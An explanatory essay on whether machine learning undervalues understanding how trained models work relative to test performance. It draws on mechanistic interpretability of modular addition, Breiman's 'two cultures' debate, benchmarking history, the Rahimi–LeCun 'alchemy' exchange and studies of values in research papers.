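# Should machine learning value understanding how a trained model works, or only its performance?

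## What does it mean to understand how a trained model solves a problem?

In machine learning, a program learns to solve a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The resulting program, called a trained model, may reliably detect tumours in scans or predict the shapes of proteins even though nobody can explain how it reaches its answers. People can judge a model by its performance alone, meaning how well its outputs score on a stated task. They can also ask for a communicable explanation, meaning an account of what the model does that one person can give another, who can then check it and use it. Researchers disagree about whether the field gives such explanations too little weight, and about how well people need to understand a system before they use it.

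### What training does and what a test measures

Mathematically, a model is a function. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, write it as f_θ(x), where x is the input, f_θ(x) is the prediction, and θ stands for the parameters, the numbers that training sets. In supervised learning, the most common kind, engineers collect examples labelled with the right answers, such as scans that doctors have marked "tumour" or "no tumour". The parameters start out more or less random. The computer runs the model on some examples and measures the loss, which is how far the outputs are from the right answers. It then works out which way to change each parameter to lower the loss, shifts them all slightly that way, and repeats the process. Training may take thousands or millions of these rounds.

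Engineers choose the data, the general form of the function and the rule for adjusting its parameters. In a neural network, that form is a series of layers of simple units ("neurons"), each of which adds up weighted inputs and passes on a result. Nobody chooses the final parameter values or writes the procedure they implement. That procedure is the learned solution, as distinct from the training method that produced it.

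A model with enough parameters can memorize its training examples and be useless on anything else. Engineers therefore run a held-out test, scoring the model on data they kept out of training. A benchmark is a task, dataset and scoring method shared by many teams. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) points out that the usual practice assumes the training and test examples come from a random split of the same collection. A high score is good evidence that the model will work on more data of the same kind.

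A high test score is much stronger evidence about how a model will do on data like the test data than about anything else. Lipton imagines a collection of pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier could learn to label everything orange a basketball, and it would still score well on held-out pictures, because the only orange objects in those are basketballs too. This is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training and test data but isn't what the task is about. It fails under distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the test data. Shift can happen without anyone trying to cause it, as when an online shop adds new products and its customers' tastes change.

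*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that there are many possible algorithms for any given task. Success at the task therefore does not reveal which one a model uses, even if the model takes no shortcut.

### Four things that people call understanding

A person may understand the training method, as its designers do in the sense that they can state every step of it. For linear models, which add up weighted inputs, Lipton observes that mathematicians can also prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. There is no such guarantee for deep neural networks, which have many layers.

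A separate question is why learning works in general, that is, why a network fitted to one set of examples does well on others. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that computer scientists still struggle to explain this. One proposal, which Beisbart and Räz (2022) discuss in *Philosophy of science at sea*, appeals to a trade-off between predicting accurately and compressing the input. Such a theory, if correct, would apply to many networks but would not describe the procedure inside any one of them.

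Understanding one model's learned solution means knowing what the network does with its inputs, step by step, to arrive at its outputs. People may also want to understand a single output, such as why a bank's model turned down a particular applicant. An answer to the applicant may cite a few facts about her finances and leave most of the model unexplained. Beisbart and Räz argue that people in her position mainly want the reasons that would justify the decision, and that they can know those reasons without a full explanation of how the system works.

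The dispute over performance and understanding is mainly about learned solutions. The obstacle to understanding them is usually complexity rather than secrecy. Beisbart and Räz point out that scientists can have every parameter of a deep network and still not understand it, because the interactions among so many neurons are too complex to match with features that people recognise in the data. A system is a black box when people can observe its inputs and outputs but do not understand how it works, and it can be a black box even to the people who built it. Philosophers often call such a system "opaque". On one definition, which Beisbart and Räz take from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, a calculation is opaque when it has too many relevant steps for a human to follow in reasonable time.

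Interpretability refers to both the study of how models reach their outputs and the degree to which people can follow that process. Researchers differ on how it relates to explainability. Beisbart and Räz treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms, while Gambhir and colleagues reserve "explainable" for models whose parts scientists can connect with existing knowledge of the subject. If a network isn't explainable in this second sense, a physicist might follow its arithmetic but not see how it relates to physics.

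### Three routes to a learned solution

The most direct way to understand how a model works is to build one simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree, which is a branching series of questions. Such a model is called inherently interpretable. Under the strict standard in Lipton's article, someone with the input and the parameters must be able to work through every step in reasonable time. A looser standard requires only that each part have a plain meaning, such as "diastolic blood pressure over 150".

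Lipton uses these standards to dispute the common belief that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. A linear model with very many inputs, or a very deep decision tree, may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Weights that seem easy to interpret can also mislead. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

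Post hoc explanation uses a separate method, after training, to explain why a black-box model gave an output. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected the classification. Another technique fits a simple model that imitates the complicated one, often only for cases close to the one in question. These methods do not change the original model, so its performance does not suffer, but their explanations may not describe the calculation that actually took place. Beisbart and Räz quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's warning that such explanations are "often not reliable, and can be misleading". Lipton adds that human explanations may have the same problem, since the processes by which people decide may differ from those by which they explain their decisions.

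Mechanistic interpretability also starts from a trained black-box model, but it tries to reverse-engineer the calculation inside. It too would be post hoc under the broad definition that Gambhir and colleagues use. Williams and colleagues describe it as a search for mechanisms, meaning parts and activities whose organisation produces the behaviour. Researchers form a hypothesis about what a component does, interfere with that component, and check whether the outputs change as the hypothesis predicts. It is harder to say how well this works on large language models. On small networks it has produced some unusually complete explanations, the best known of which is for a network that adds numbers.

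### A worked example: addition modulo 113

Addition modulo 12 works like a clock, where three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Addition modulo 113 works the same way on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task. Transformers are the type of network behind current language models, but this one was tiny by comparison, with a little over 220,000 parameters based on the dimensions given in the paper. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4. The team trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

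The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the pairs held out of training. Its accuracy on those pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". They could tell from the score that the network could now add, but not how it did so.

Nanda and colleagues found that it turns addition into rotation. The central identity is one from school trigonometry:

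cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Here w = 2πk/113, where k, the frequency, is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers wind round a circle before returning to the start. A complete turn ends where it began, so 113 lands in the same place as 0, as the task requires. The procedure runs as follows.

1. A lookup table, the embedding, converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. It does this for five main frequencies: k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
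2. The middle of the network combines these values into cos(w(a + b)), by the identity above, and into sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb). The middle consists of an attention layer, which brings together information from different positions in the input, and a layer of 512 neurons.
3. For every candidate answer c from 0 to 112, the last part of the network computes cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc). This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
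4. The network adds up the results for the five frequencies. The candidate with the highest total is its answer.

In the earlier example of 100 + 20, suppose the frequencies count equally. For the candidate 7, a + b − c is 113, which is a whole number of turns at every frequency, so all five cosines equal 1 and the total is 5. For the candidate 8, the cosines are roughly 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which add up to about −2. A single frequency would give the right answer almost no lead, because some wrong candidate is always only 1/113 of a turn away, where the cosine is still 0.998. Using five frequencies widens the lead, because a wrong candidate with a high cosine at one frequency has low cosines at others.

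A formula can fit a network's outputs without describing its workings, so Nanda and colleagues checked the inside as well. The sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 followed a simple formula in a single frequency closely (over 85% of their variance). The more telling tests were ablations, in which the researchers removed or replaced parts of the calculation:

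- Replacing those 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged.
- Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss significantly. Deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%, so the remainder had been acting as noise.
- The account implies that just ten patterns of neuron activity, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, carry the answer. Keeping only those ten halved the loss. Removing them made the network worse than uniform guessing.

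This explanation is fully communicable, because a reader can follow it with a pocket calculator and test it on the published model. It also showed Nanda and colleagues which frequencies to look for, so they could track them through training. They found that the network was building the rotation procedure between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while its held-out score stayed flat. The score jumped at the end of this gradual process, as a standard penalty on large parameters removed the memorised answers. However, the researchers could not predict when the jump would come, and the analysis took a great deal of manual work.

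Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, objected that this account described what enters and leaves the layer of neurons without explaining how the neurons turn one into the other. They supplied that explanation for a closely related kind of network, in which the neurons together approximate an integral, each contributing the area of one thin rectangle under a curve. In their view, running the layer on every possible input shows no understanding, and an explanation is useful if it lets someone prove limits on the layer's behaviour with less computation than that.

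Knowing the learned solution also does not explain why training finds it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that training need not discover circular features just because they can represent modular addition. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers an account of both the learned solution and why training finds it, for two-layer networks. It appeared three years after Nanda and colleagues worked out what their own network did.

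### The same score from different procedures

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported that networks can learn different procedures for modular addition, so an explanation of one network may not apply to another. They trained networks to add modulo 59 and varied the attention layer. A standard transformer reached perfect accuracy using the rotation procedure, which they named the Clock. A version whose attention always gives both numbers equal weight also reached perfect accuracy, but it used a different procedure, which they named the Pizza.

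The Pizza procedure also starts by placing the numbers on a circle, but it then takes the midpoint between them, which falls inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can read off the answer from the "slice" in which the midpoint lies. The resulting score for a candidate c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first depends on the distance between a and b, so Zhong and colleagues tested whether the correct answer's score varied with that distance. It did in the equal-weight network, but the standard network did not show this pattern. When they reduced the equal-weight network to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its outputs and the Clock formula about 75%.

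Unlike the Clock, the procedure is weak when two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is at the centre and belongs to no slice. The network compensates by using several circles with different spacings. Accuracy was 91.4% with three circles but fell to 32.8% with one.

Many networks used neither procedure in a recognisable form. Of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy on held-out data, only about 34% passed the study's strict test for a circular arrangement of the numbers. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work. This seems at odds with *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), which describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of this task.

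Later work has also challenged the contrast between Clock and Pizza. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined whole groups of neurons together in trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. The supposed Clock network contained the same disc of midpoints as the Pizza network. They conclude that the two use one algorithm and that the Clock, though possible in theory, does not arise naturally. This is a serious objection because they re-examined the same networks. It does not show that all networks use a single procedure, though, since a network that received the two numbers side by side, without first adding or mixing them, had a clearly different internal geometry.

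How different two procedures are depends partly on the level of detail at which they are described. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats Clock and Pizza as two versions of one abstract method, in which each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates and the overlap between groups identifies the answer. The paper compares them to a search algorithm that two programmers implement with different data structures. Williams and colleagues argue more generally that no level of description is uniquely correct, and that the choice should depend on what the explanation is for. The abstract method may be enough to explain why all these networks can add, but an engineer needs to know about the midpoints to predict which pairs of numbers a network will add incorrectly after losing all but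 one of its circles.

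## Why did machine learning come to judge models by performance?

Taking a trained network apart, as Nanda and colleagues did, is slow, and most researchers instead judge a model by its score on held-out data. The statistician Leo Breiman gave the best-known defence of that practice in *Statistical Modeling* (2001). He told fellow statisticians that they relied too much on models that were easy to read and too little on checking how well models predicted.

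### Breiman's two cultures

Breiman pictured nature as a black box. Inputs x, such as a patient's blood tests, go in, and an output y, such as whether the patient survives, comes out. Statisticians want to predict y for new patients and to learn how nature connects x with y.

In what Breiman called the data-modelling culture, statisticians start by assuming a form for the process inside the box, such as a linear regression, y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + ε, where ε is random noise. They estimate the weights b from the data, check that the assumed form seems to fit the data, and then draw conclusions about nature from the weights. In the algorithmic culture, researchers treat the inside of the box as unknown. They look for any function f(x) that predicts y well, such as a decision tree or a neural network, and test it on data not used to fit it. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged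 to the data-modelling culture.

Breiman's views came from thirteen years as a consultant. One project for the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to forecast ozone levels in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead, using more than 450 weather variables. The team fitted regressions to five years of data and tested them on the next two. The forecasts gave too many false alarms, and the project failed. In another project, Breiman built a decision tree to detect chlorine in chemical compounds, and it was 95% accurate on a test set of 5,000. When he described the method to a prominent statistician, the statistician first asked what model Breiman had assumed for the data.

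Breiman argued that conclusions drawn from a fitted model describe the model, and apply to nature only if the two are alike. The usual checks are poor at detecting when they differ. In his simulation with seven input variables and a controlled degree of nonlinearity, standard tests did not reject a linear model until the nonlinearity was extreme. Many models can therefore pass these checks but lead to different conclusions about which inputs matter, which he called the Rashomon effect. Prediction is a more direct check because it measures how close the model's output is to nature's for the same new case.

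His main example used the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Someone who predicted survival for every patient would be wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression, a standard data model, made wrong predictions for 17.4% of held-out patients. A random forest, in which many randomised decision trees vote on the answer, made wrong predictions for 12.3%.

Breiman then used each model to identify which of the 19 variables mattered. The regression's weights suggested variables 7 and 11, but a regression on those two alone had an error of 22.9%, worse than predicting survival for everyone. For the forest, he shuffled the values of one variable at a time among held-out patients and measured how much the error rose. This identified variables 12 and 17, and a forest using either one alone had an error of 14.3%. Even logistic regression did better with variable 12 alone (15.7%) than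 with all 19.

The example is striking because the model that nobody could read gave better information about the disease than the one doctors found easy to interpret. But the example is small, with a gap of about eight patients between the two models, and a variable that helps predict death need not cause it. Breiman still cared about understanding, and his advice was to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why".

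### Objections from statisticians

David Cox, a leading statistician of the time, wrote a reply printed with Breiman's article. He accepted, "somewhat against the grain", that a black box may be best when the new cases closely resemble the old ones, as in short-term economic forecasting or flood warnings. But people often need predictions for quite different conditions. Cox asked how the epidemic of variant CJD, the human form of mad cow disease, would develop in Britain, and how many cancers the United States would avoid by cutting medical X-rays by 10%. A held-out sample of past data can't test an answer to either question. Cox thought such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process.

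Breiman agreed about these cases, but objected that Cox allowed black boxes only a minor role and ignored fields that depended on them, such as pattern recognition. He also pointed out that a book Cox had co-written analysed four data sets but never reported how well the models predicted.

Breiman had criticised Bradley Efron's work with Persi Diaconis on the hepatitis data. Efron replied that prediction alone is only occasionally enough. Any method that reads handwritten addresses correctly is enough for the post office, but the doctor who began the hepatitis study also wanted to understand the disease. Efron thought that scientists should find out how black boxes work and use what they learn to make better ones. He also warned that new methods always look better than old ones, because researchers can easily choose favourable examples or put less effort into tuning the old method.

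A third commentator, Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, warned that good results on a test sample do not guarantee good results later, because conditions change. Breiman's remedy was to rebuild the model with data from the new conditions. That works for credit scoring, where new data keep arriving, but it would not have helped forecast variant CJD.

Statisticians were still arguing about the article twenty years later. Gelman (2021), in *Reflections on Breiman's Two Cultures of Statistical Modeling*, thinks Breiman was right about the benefits of flexible predictive methods for complex problems. But Gelman thinks Breiman was wrong to dismiss Bayesian statistics, which combines data with prior assumptions, because a Bayesian can use a model to predict without believing that it is true. Gelman also describes the frustration of black-box fitting when an answer looks wrong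 and the user can't easily see how to get a better one. Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, sides with Cox. Held-out testing assumes that the test data are statistically equivalent to the new data that matter, and Kass finds this reasonable in much of business and technology but "staggeringly strange" in most of science.

In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (2020), the computer scientist Judea Pearl, known for his work on causation, writes that he first took Breiman to be separating descriptions of data from models of how nature produces them. On rereading, he concluded that both of Breiman's cultures only describe data, one in a readable form and the other in an unreadable one. Neither can predict what will happen if someone intervenes. Pearl writes p(y | x) for the probability of y when we observe x, and p(y | do(x)) for its probability when we make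 x happen. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. However accurately a model predicts observed data, we need experiments or assumptions about causes to get the second probability from the first.

Pearl nevertheless defends using black boxes for part of the work. People use a causal model they can read to decide what to estimate and how to remove bias, and an uninterpretable algorithm does the fitting. This answers part of Cox's objection, but only where someone understands the subject well enough to supply the causal model.

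### What a shared test can settle

Breiman was describing a practice that computer scientists had already begun to organise on a large scale. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces it to a series of promises that researchers failed to keep. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a substantial part of a visual system. Researchers made similar promises about translation and object recognition, and fell far short of them. After funding cuts, officials at DARPA, the US defence research agency that paid for much of this work, had to decide whether researchers were making any progress.

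In the late 1980s DARPA adopted what became the Common Task Framework. Entrants all worked on the same specific problem with the same training data, and their results were scored on data they had not seen. A modern benchmark adds a public ranking. *More than Marketing?* (2024) cites the computational linguist Kenneth Church on the further benefit of "hill climbing", in which researchers who could measure their systems easily and often could improve them in small steps. Others spread the method beyond DARPA's projects. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, describe how David Aha, then a graduate student, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to use, so that researchers could rank learning algorithms on the same test data.

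The score has a precise meaning. For a model f and n test examples, the measured error is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ is the penalty for predicting f(xᵢ) when the right answer is yᵢ. The quantity of interest is the expected error R(f), the average penalty over all the cases that the same source could produce. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions under which R̂(f) is a good estimate of R(f):

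- The test data must be independent of the model, so nobody may train on them.
- The examples must be independent draws from one fixed source.
- There must be enough of them. With 10,000 examples and a measured error of 10%, for instance, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points.

None of these conditions concerns how f works. A team that believes in grammar rules and a team that believes in word statistics can agree on who made fewer mistakes, even if they disagree about everything else. Argument could not settle such disputes, because each side judged the other's approach by its own idea of a good model. A shared test also helps with Efron's worry about unfair comparisons, because each team can tune its own method while somebody else keeps the answers. Keeping the answers secret matters because, as *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms*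 (2025) points out, researchers who can see the test set may report only the results that suit them.

Benchmarks did a great deal to help neural networks gain acceptance. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher interviewed for *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalls "a lot of stigma" around deep learning. He thinks minds began to change only after striking results on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark that the whole field understood, and that without such benchmarks the change might have taken many more years.

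Rankings also seem to be more reliable than the scores behind them. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) reports that when researchers recreated the test sets of ImageNet and another image benchmark, CIFAR-10, the models kept their order, but their accuracy figures did not carry over to the new sets. A benchmark can therefore be a good guide to which of two methods is better even when its scores poorly predict how often the better one will be right in use.

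### Chomsky's complaint and Norvig's reply

Some critics accepted the scores but denied that they measured scientific success. In 2011, at a symposium for MIT's 150th anniversary, the linguist Noam Chomsky said that work on statistical models of language had adopted a notion of success new to the history of science, one that "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data". He thought linguists should look for the principles that explain why language is as it is, and that a machine that imitates sentences does not supply them.

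The computer scientist Peter Norvig replied at length in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He had spent about 14 years trying to make language systems work with logical rules before switching to probabilities. He agrees that engineering success is not the goal of science, but he counts it as evidence, though not proof, that a model has got something right. He also denies that this notion of success is new. He looked through then-current issues of *Science* and *Cell* and the 2010 Nobel Prizes in science, and judged that all of the work was more about modelling the world accurately than about providing insight. He admits that this is difficult to judge and that he may be biased.

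Norvig has a stronger case where Chomsky had made a testable claim. Chomsky had observed that "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse order are not, although no English speaker would have seen either one. He used this to argue against statistical models based on word sequences. Norvig trained a crude model of this kind on books published between 1800 and 1954, before the sentence became famous. The model assigned the grammatical version a probability about 10,000 times higher.

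Norvig also shows that a rule can be easy to pass on and still be wrong. Schoolchildren learn "I before E except after C". In a trillion words of English text, "I before E" alone is right 79.3% of the time. Adding the exception lowers this to 75.3%, because words such as "science" and "ancient" outnumber those that follow it. A table of the probabilities of all four-letter sequences would be far more accurate, though he concedes that it would offer no concise insight into spelling.

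Another of Norvig's examples supports Cox's objection that the advantage of an explanation appears when conditions move beyond the data. When n justices of the US Supreme Court meet, each shakes hands with every other, which makes n(n − 1)/2 handshakes. A table that lists the answers for zero to nine justices describes the same function, so no test on a court of nine could distinguish the table from the formula. Yet Norvig notes that the formula is more useful if Congress adds a justice. The formula gives 45 handshakes for a court of ten, but the table has no entry for ten.

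Norvig believes that Chomsky was really objecting to Breiman's algorithmic culture, and this seems right. Chomsky wanted to know why language has the structure it has, and a low error rate doesn't explain that. But his complaint gives an engineer no reason to prefer a less accurate translation system.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, goes further. He argues from the history of the field that human understanding of a task has repeatedly got in the way of performance. Building researchers' knowledge into a system helps for a while, he says, but then progress stalls and a general method that uses much more computation overtakes it.

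Sutton's cases run from the 1970s to the 2010s. In a DARPA-sponsored speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. The computer that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Search also succeeded in the board game Go about 20 years later, in programs that also learned by playing themselves. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes with neural networks. Sutton attributes the pattern to the falling cost of computation, which favors methods that can use more of it.

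These are major cases, but Sutton picked them because they fit his argument, and the vision example fits only partly. He notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image. This design builds in the human knowledge that moving a cat to another part of a picture doesn't change what it is.

Sutton's lesson is about what designers should put into a system before training, so it leaves room for studying the system afterwards. Nanda and colleagues, for example, built in nothing about arithmetic, trained a network to do modular addition, and then worked out the procedure it had learned. Sutton also claims that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex", so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. If this is also true of trained networks, short explanations of them will usually be wrong or incomplete.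 The rotation procedure for modular addition is a counterexample, but that task already has a short mathematical description, and recognising a face may not.

### The "alchemy" dispute

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google said in a speech at NIPS, then the name of the field's main annual conference, that machine learning had become alchemy. He was accepting a test-of-time award that he and Benjamin Recht had won for an older paper. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* reports that he credited alchemists with metallurgy, glass-making and medicines. But they also believed they could turn base metals into gold, and scientists later had to dismantle their theories. Rahimi said that machine learning now affected health care and public debate, and he wanted such systems to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge".

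Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook and one of the inventors of modern neural networks, answered the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the comparison insulting and wrong. He agreed that understanding is good, but argued that inventions have almost always come before their theory, as the telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He thought this was because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has practical importance. He compared blaming engineers for the missing theory to criticising James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Sadi Carnot, who founded its theory.

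LeCun also thought the demand for theory was dangerous, because it had done harm before. No theorem guaranteed that training a neural network would reach a good solution. By his account, researchers therefore abandoned neural networks for more than ten years in favor of methods with proofs, even though neural networks worked well in practice. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. The methods he mocked included "random feature" methods, the subject of the paper for which Rahimi and Recht had just won their award.

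Rahimi replied within hours, in a milder tone, with *Response to Yann LeCun*. He wrote that the problem was "one of pedagogy" and that mathematics for its own sake would not help. He respected people who build working systems by intuition, and said the field needed them. But newcomers found the work mystifying, because experts talked about entire models rather than small building blocks. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems, so that people with good intuitions could pass those intuitions on.

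LeCun accepted the point about teaching but doubted that the simple theorems existed. According to Synced, he suggested that neural networks might be like the three-body problem, the motion of three objects under one another's gravity, for which physicists have no general formula.

A blog post from early 2018, *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, argued that it is sensible to start where the light is good and work outwards if the goal is to map the ground, although someone who wants the keys should look where they fell.

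### From training methods to learned solutions

Rahimi and LeCun were arguing about why some training methods work, why others fail, and how to choose between them. Rahimi told *Science* (2018) that his concern was "an entire field that's become a black box", rather than a single system that is one, although Synced reported the speech as a complaint about the black-box problem. Hutson (2018) describes the same charge in *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*: researchers lack rigorous criteria for choosing one design over another.

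LeCun's steam engine example supports using a training method before anyone can explain why it works, but it is weaker support for using a trained network before anyone can explain what it learned. Watt had no thermodynamics, but he could say what the piston and the condenser did because people had designed them, and nobody designed the procedure inside a trained network. Thermodynamics also applied to every steam engine, whereas an explanation of one network may not fit the next, as the work on modular addition showed. The history suggests that people can use a device safely and profitably before they fully understand it, but it gives no reason to expect explanations of particular networks to emerge without deliberate work.

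The story of the abandoned neural networks does apply to learned solutions, because an organisation that refuses every model it can't explain may give up a better one. But LeCun's account of the history is incomplete. Researchers left neural networks partly because of test scores. In 2001 Breiman reported that support vector machines were beginning to replace neural networks because they had proved more accurate. On a set of handwritten postcode digits, support vector machines had an error of 4.1%, against 5.1% for a neural network designed for those data. Theory had helped to produce the more accurate method, which grew out of Vladimir Vapnik's theorems about how well a classifier will do on new cases.

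Rahimi's request for "simple experiments" carries over most easily to explaining what a trained network has learned. To communicate such an explanation, researchers need experiments that one of them can describe and another can repeat, such as removing one frequency at a time from the addition network. LeCun's doubt about simple theorems also carries over, since a large network may have no short description. But physicists who lack a formula for the motion of three bodies still know the law that governs it and can say which features of the motion matter. A trained network's parameters are the equivalent of that law, yet people who have them often can't say which features of the network matter.

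In a later conversation, published in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun recommends training models to predict complicated phenomena such as turbulence or the behaviour of new materials. He says these are "not necessarily models that explain anything", but they can be accurate enough and much faster than calculation from basic equations. He calls this a new way of doing science.

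In the same conversation, LeCun says that science is centred on communication. Researchers must publish how an idea works so that others can challenge it, because people who work in secret fool themselves. He also argues that much of science is finding good representations. The planets' backward loops became easy to predict once astronomers put the Sun at the centre, and the ideal gas law works by ignoring individual molecules. He wants machines to find such representations by themselves. But the people who train a network may not understand the representation it learns, even if it is useful for prediction, while astronomers could teach the Sun-centred model to anyone.

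## Does the research culture undervalue understanding?

Rahimi and LeCun argued mainly from history and examples. Other researchers have counted how often papers appeal to understanding and measured how strongly research aimed at understanding influences the rest of the field. These studies can show whether researchers give understanding less weight than performance. Whether they give it too little also depends on what understanding is good for, which the studies don't measure.

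### What influential papers appeal to

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied 100 of the most cited papers from the 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 editions of two leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS. They read each abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and recorded every quality presented as desirable. They labelled over 3,500 sentences and identified 59 values.

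Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalization (working well on new data or tasks) in 89%, building on past work in 88%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. Understanding is not among these six. The first version of Birhane and colleagues' study (2021) did include "researcher understanding" in the top six, but quantitative evidence replaced it in the revision. The final version still mentions understanding as one of the needs that authors cite to justify a project. Highly cited papers therefore do appeal to understanding, though less often than to performance.

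The way the team grouped its labels affects the ranking. A paper counted towards efficiency if it appealed to any of eight qualities, including speed, low cost and memory use, while understanding was a single label. A paper could also earn the understanding label without explaining what any particular trained network does. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* gives examples in its appendices, including a sentence about finding the reasons for the success of batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training, and another expressing hope for a better understanding of certain probability distributions.

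Pairs of annotators agreed on 87% of their decisions about sentences, but they agreed only moderately on which values appeared in a given paper, scoring 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They agreed much better on which values were most common overall, so the top of the ranking is more reliable than the label on any one paper.

If a paper reports a high score and then explains it, the study counts the paper under both performance and understanding, so the results can't show that authors gave up one for the other. The study also leaves out rejected papers, which matter if the complaint is that reviewers reject work that offers explanations. Choosing papers by citations may also favor work on performance, because researchers cite a dataset or method whenever they use it.

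In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) labelled 1,032 sentences by hand and used them to build word lists for ten values. They then searched for those words in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022, not just those of famous papers. Abstracts in computer vision and other AI subfields stressed performance, generalizability and novelty. The value that combined understanding a phenomenon with having a theoretical basis became more prominent over the decade in the interdisciplinary group of fields, which includes computational biology.

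In the AI subfields, seven of the ten values became more common, which looks more like authors advertising more qualities than a shift from understanding to performance. But word lists may detect some values better than others. When Birhane and colleagues tried automatic labelling, their classifiers recognised performance well, because authors express it in a few standard words such as "accuracy", and did poorly on most other values. Jiang and colleagues got better results from their lists, but abstracts also leave little room to explain anything.

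### How far work on understanding influences other research

A field might praise understanding but ignore the research that provides it. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language. They built a network of 185,384 papers, made up of every paper from the field's two main conferences, ACL and EMNLP, between 2018 and 2023, the papers these cited, and the papers that cited them. They also surveyed 138 people in the field.

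They defined "interpretability and analysis" as work that aims at a deeper understanding of how language systems behave or work inside, so a study of where a model fails would count even if nobody looked inside it. The number of such papers at the two conferences rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any topic that had its own track throughout. A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper from the same year. Only papers on ethics and on large language models did better against interpretability papers that year. Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the speciality.

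These results count against the idea that the field ignores such research. But researchers cited the leading interpretability papers mostly as background, and the leading papers on other topics mostly for their methods. Mosbach and colleagues also examined the 50 most cited papers outside interpretability, which were mainly popular datasets, models and methods. According to the database Semantic Scholar, which marks some citations as highly influential, 22 of the 50 were highly influenced by at least one interpretability paper. Without the same figure for other specialities, it is hard to tell whether that is low.

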